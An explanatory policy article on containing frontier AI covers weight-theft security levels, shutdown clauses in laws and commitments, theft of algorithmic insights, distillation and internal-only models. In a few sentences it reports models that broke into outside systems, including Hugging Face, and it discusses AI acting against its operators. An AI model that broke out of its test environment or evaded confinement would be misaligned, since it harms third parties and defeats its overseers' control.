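In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The limits were among more than 100 security controls in AI Safety Level 3, a package introduced with the model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, according to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company also began to require two people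 to authorise access to the weights, and to let staff computers run only approved programs.

Anthropic's levels are separate from RAND's, despite the similar names. Anthropic designed these measures to protect the weights from non-state attackers. Its policy covered basic risks from insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for governments. The announcement is good evidence that a company with a large public service can put some limit on outgoing data. An outsider would need to know that limit and the size of the model to judge how much protection the limit gives.

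That same month, Thiergart said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops. RAND's measures forbid this from SL2 upwards, because a company can't guard copies that its staff carry around. Thiergart expected companies to end the practice, and said that some leading companies were well behind the rest.

A former head of cybersecurity at the NSA and senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard. The staff's help suggests that the two companies take the problem seriously, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the document.

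### What the draft leaves open

The most important open question is how to train one model at several sites. During training, groups of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which can be about as large as the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte update would take 93 days to leave an enclave. The draft bans direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to move anything above the cap on encrypted drives.

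Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules might make training across sites infeasible. They speculate that a company could do part of the training separately at each site and exchange drives once a day. This would be very different from current practice, and they don't claim it would work. The alternative is to put all the chips for a training run in one place, which needs a great deal of power and space.

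A network connection would be far more convenient, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any number of encryptors could protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. If not, the links that the draft allows between offices and data centres might not be secure either.

The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a site meets the standard. It also leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. A security officer whose employer is racing a competitor would be under pressure to approve the building.

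The equipment also has to keep working. An encryptor should block all traffic when it fails, so with two in a row, a fault in either one cuts the link. The draft leaves open how to provide spares without weakening the protection. At SL5, RAND would have staff leave a service down rather than plug in an outside device to repair it.

### Could any of this stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation, and good evidence supports them on software. RAND cites an earlier study of software flaws that the developers of attack tools had found and kept secret. The median flaw stayed unknown to anyone else for five years. A state with dozens of such flaws could get past several software defences in a row, which is why RAND asks for so many layers. A state can also recruit employees or tamper with equipment before delivery.

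Pessimists also doubt that companies would adopt the measures. A company that isolated its network, rebuilt its data centres and accepted only a few trusted suppliers might fall behind competitors that did not. On this view, governments and companies should do more to prepare for what happens after a theft.

The strongest measures don't depend on perfect software. An attacker who uses a secret flaw to take control of a computer still can't make a slow cable carry more data. To take a terabyte, the attacker would need to stay hidden for months, tamper with the hardware that limits the data rate or get insiders to carry the weights out. States can do all of these things, but each takes longer and exposes more people to discovery than a remote attack. Thiergart similarly said in 2025 that companies could certainly make attacks much more expensive.

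The measures are therefore worth having even if SL5 never stops every state. But a government relying on them to keep a dangerous model secret indefinitely would be taking a much bigger risk than a company trying to delay a theft by a year or two.

RAND thought reaching SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was probably about three years late.

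The schedule leaves little room for delay, since secure chips and buildings need years of planning. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the buildings meant to protect them.

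## Where do these ideas help or mislead policy?

Since 2024, policymakers have included an off switch in bills, laws and voluntary commitments, some of which also cover the security of model weights. Such wording helps if it makes a company prepare for a specific event, but misleads if people take it as evidence of a protection that nobody has built. To judge a text, it helps to know which aim of containment it serves (preventing theft, confining an AI or shutting it down), whether it names a mechanism and whether anyone has to test that mechanism.

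| Text | Aim | Mechanism named | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Mainly shutdown, but also theft and confinement | None | Yearly outside audit, but no shutdown drill |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Shutdown | A stop button "or a similar procedure" | General compliance testing by the provider |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Not building or releasing a dangerous model; also theft | None | Companies judge themselves |
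| California's SB 53 (2025) | Theft | None; developers describe their own practices | No outside audit |
| White House accord (2026) | Confinement | None in the published accounts | External auditor, with no date for finishing |

### California's shutdown clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The bill left the method to the developer and did not define "promptly".

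Other parts of the bill were more specific. They required a developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would shut a model down and, when shutting one down, to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that ran large computing clusters needed a similar ability to stop customers' models, which would have let someone other than the developer act. The bill also required reasonable protection against hackers and a report to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of any theft or "escape" of the weights.

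The requirements for testing were weaker. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement describing any tests that supported it. But nobody had to stop a running model and time the shutdown, unless the state added this to its rules for auditors. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the duty, but a fine was possible only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company might therefore not have been fined for an untested switch until the switch failed.

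The best-known objection to the clause concerned open models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source work, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might later delete. Supporters replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still release a model openly after testing it for highly hazardous capabilities.

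Most of Li's objection does not apply to the final text, which did not require developers to shut down copies that other people controlled. Developers still had a reason to hesitate before releasing a model, because they remained responsible for versions that other people had modified with less than $10 million of computing, as the commentator thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. Limiting the shutdown clause to copies the developer controlled protected open-source work, but it also meant that the clause could not stop a downloaded or stolen copy. A voter who heard that California had required a kill switch might not have realised this.

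Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A later analysis by the California Assembly quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

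### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, for example if the software controls medical equipment. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against its requirements, which should include checking that the stop function works. It does not set a time limit for stopping a system or require overseers to practise doing so.

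The stop button in Article 14 stops one system in one use. If an employer halts a recruitment tool built on a company's language model, the model keeps running for everyone else. Article 14 is a sensible rule for products, but it doesn't give European authorities a way to switch off a frontier model.

A stop button also depends on somebody noticing that they should press it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who said that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people who trust a system are less likely to notice its failures. Article 14 acknowledges such problems more than the essay claims, since it requires overseers to be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to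 rely too much on a machine's output. But knowing about the bias does not remove it, and overseers may need regular practice with staged failures.

### The "kill switch" agreed in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, including a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. CNBC and other news outlets reported this as an agreement to a kill switch, but the promise includes no method for stopping a model that is already running.

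The real promise is better than a kill switch in one respect, because a company that never builds a dangerous model has nothing to shut down and no weights for anyone to steal. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, usually while competing with the other signatories. A reader who believed the headlines would have thought an emergency device existed, and might have paid less attention to who set the thresholds.

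The companies also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. This promise attracted less attention than the supposed kill switch, although it is closer to what security engineers recommend.

### Newer rules on weights and confinement

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. It sets no minimum level of protection and does not require a shutdown capability. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more useful in one respect, because it has developers of the riskiest models state which kinds of attacker their security should stop. People outside the company can then compare the security measures with the threat, as they can with RAND's security levels.

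The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also includes an item on high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, according to the contents list on Chiang's website. A standard for those buildings could later help AI companies, but the item does not require them to adopt one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is mainly about confinement. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole process.

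The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

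In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the controls should ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways". This describes a result but not a mechanism, so a company could try to achieve it with an air gap, a filtered connection or monitoring software, which differ greatly in strength. The auditors will therefore need to know what each company's standards require. An auditor could directly check a standard that included trying to reach the internet from inside each test environment, but would have little to check if the standard only required appropriate safeguards.

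The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although under the text governments might eventually turn the measures into law. He also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Published accounts of the accord do not mention a shutdown capability or the theft of weights, so a company could apparently keep every promise in it and still be unprepared to shut down a model or prevent the theft of its weights.

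### What a simple demand can achieve

A demand as simple as "have an off switch" can be useful because a company that must show it has one has to prepare for a quick shutdown, which it might otherwise put off doing until an emergency.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports this argument. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company began writing clearer rules on who could stop a test. SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training started, to write down its conditions for a shutdown. Written conditions would not have helped anyone notice the break-in sooner, but they might have left less to decide once someone did.

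Politicians can also explain an off switch more easily than an egress limit, and most voters already want an off switch. A popular idea can help a detailed law pass, but the legislature may keep the idea and drop details such as a deadline for stopping the model, a named person with the authority to stop it and a yearly drill. A drill need not cut off the public, because a company can practise on a model still being tested or move its customers to a backup.

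### Secrets outside the weight file

Policies that protect only the weights leave out the methods used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, and in a July 2026 study they identified 44 attack vectors against them. Most also threaten weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of an employee in conversation, learning it from a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

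The study drew on a workshop with 20 experts, who rated recruitment and other human spying as the most serious threat. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former staff.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers need its methods every day, and those methods are in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might also reveal a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

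The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the secrets so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate the protection of insights on a separate five-level scale, and a company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Compliance with a law requiring SL4 for weights would therefore be little evidence of how well the company protected the knowledge needed to build the next model.

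Better methods also reduce the value of guarding an old model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, the fall over three years (36 months) would be:

share of the original computing power = 0.5^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 4%

A rival could then match the guarded model with about one twenty-third of the computing power its developer used, without stealing anything. Even perfect security for the model's weights would therefore only delay rivals in gaining the same capability.

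Weights and methods also appeal to different thieves. A method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a criminal group would probably prefer the weights. A rival developer or a state with its own AI industry might gain more from the method.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, bypasses weight security. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI companies had run large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six.

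Such a campaign would fit easily under a cap on outgoing data. One million answers of 750 words each are about 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a percent of a one-terabyte weight file. For a service that sends out a billion such answers a day, they would be a thousandth of a day's traffic.

Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The talks took place before the agencies' warning, so the officials were defending the technique in general, not replying to the specific accusations. Their description of it is fair, since developers commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products.

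The importance of distillation is also disputed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a policy that spent heavily on guarding weights but ignored customer accounts would leave the most important route open. Closing that route with stricter identity checks and limits on requests would also affect honest customers and outside researchers who need to put many questions to a model.

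### Models that never leave the company

A company could prevent outsiders from distilling a model by never releasing it. Some people at leading AI companies are also considering this for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal.

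An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic earns money by releasing models, so it has an interest in denying that secrecy makes them safe. But the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models, supports its statement.

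Keeping a model private reduces some risks, because the public can't misuse it and rivals can't query it. It does much less to protect against an AI that acts against its operators' wishes, since the company may give an internal model more access to its own code and computers than any customer would.

Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss this danger. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it (A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, responded that companies use their most capable models internally first and sometimes never release them. He recommended that the government assess powerful internal models whatever the company plans to do with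 them.

California's bills went further in this respect. SB 1047's shutdown duty would have applied before training began, so a company could not have avoided it by keeping the model private. SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

### The costs of secrecy

Stronger security can make research slower and less open. At level 4 of their scale for protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list air-gapped networks, radio shielding, strict rules on foreign travel and reviews of what employees publish. Level 5 adds a ban on remote work, living quarters on site and a rule that bars anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. That rule is especially awkward in AI research because new ideas often combine work from several areas.

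The experts in the study disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered advanced physical security, such as shielded rooms, essential for defending against states. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether it was necessary or worth the money. For measures that hurt productivity, neither side generally disputed the heavy burden or the need for security. They disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets justified the disruption.

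Restricting access to models also harms society in some ways. If only a few companies can use the most capable models, they gain an advantage in research and business that nobody else can match. Outside scientists can't check claims about a model they can't access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods companies should share, and describe the wider question of whether to spread or restrict them as highly contested.

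Secrecy can also hide bad decisions. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the safety risks were. Readers can't verify these anonymous claims, but a company that reviews everything its staff publish would make it harder for anyone to raise such concerns.

Policy can reduce this conflict by protecting some disclosures and restricting others. Under SB 1047, developers could not have prevented employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general, and would have had to publish their safety plans with trade secrets removed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

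External auditors are another partial remedy, but they need access to the systems they check, and everyone with access is a possible insider threat. A company could let auditors run tests and read records on its premises without giving them a way to copy the weights. It would also have to let them publish their findings, or outsiders would still be relying on the company's word.
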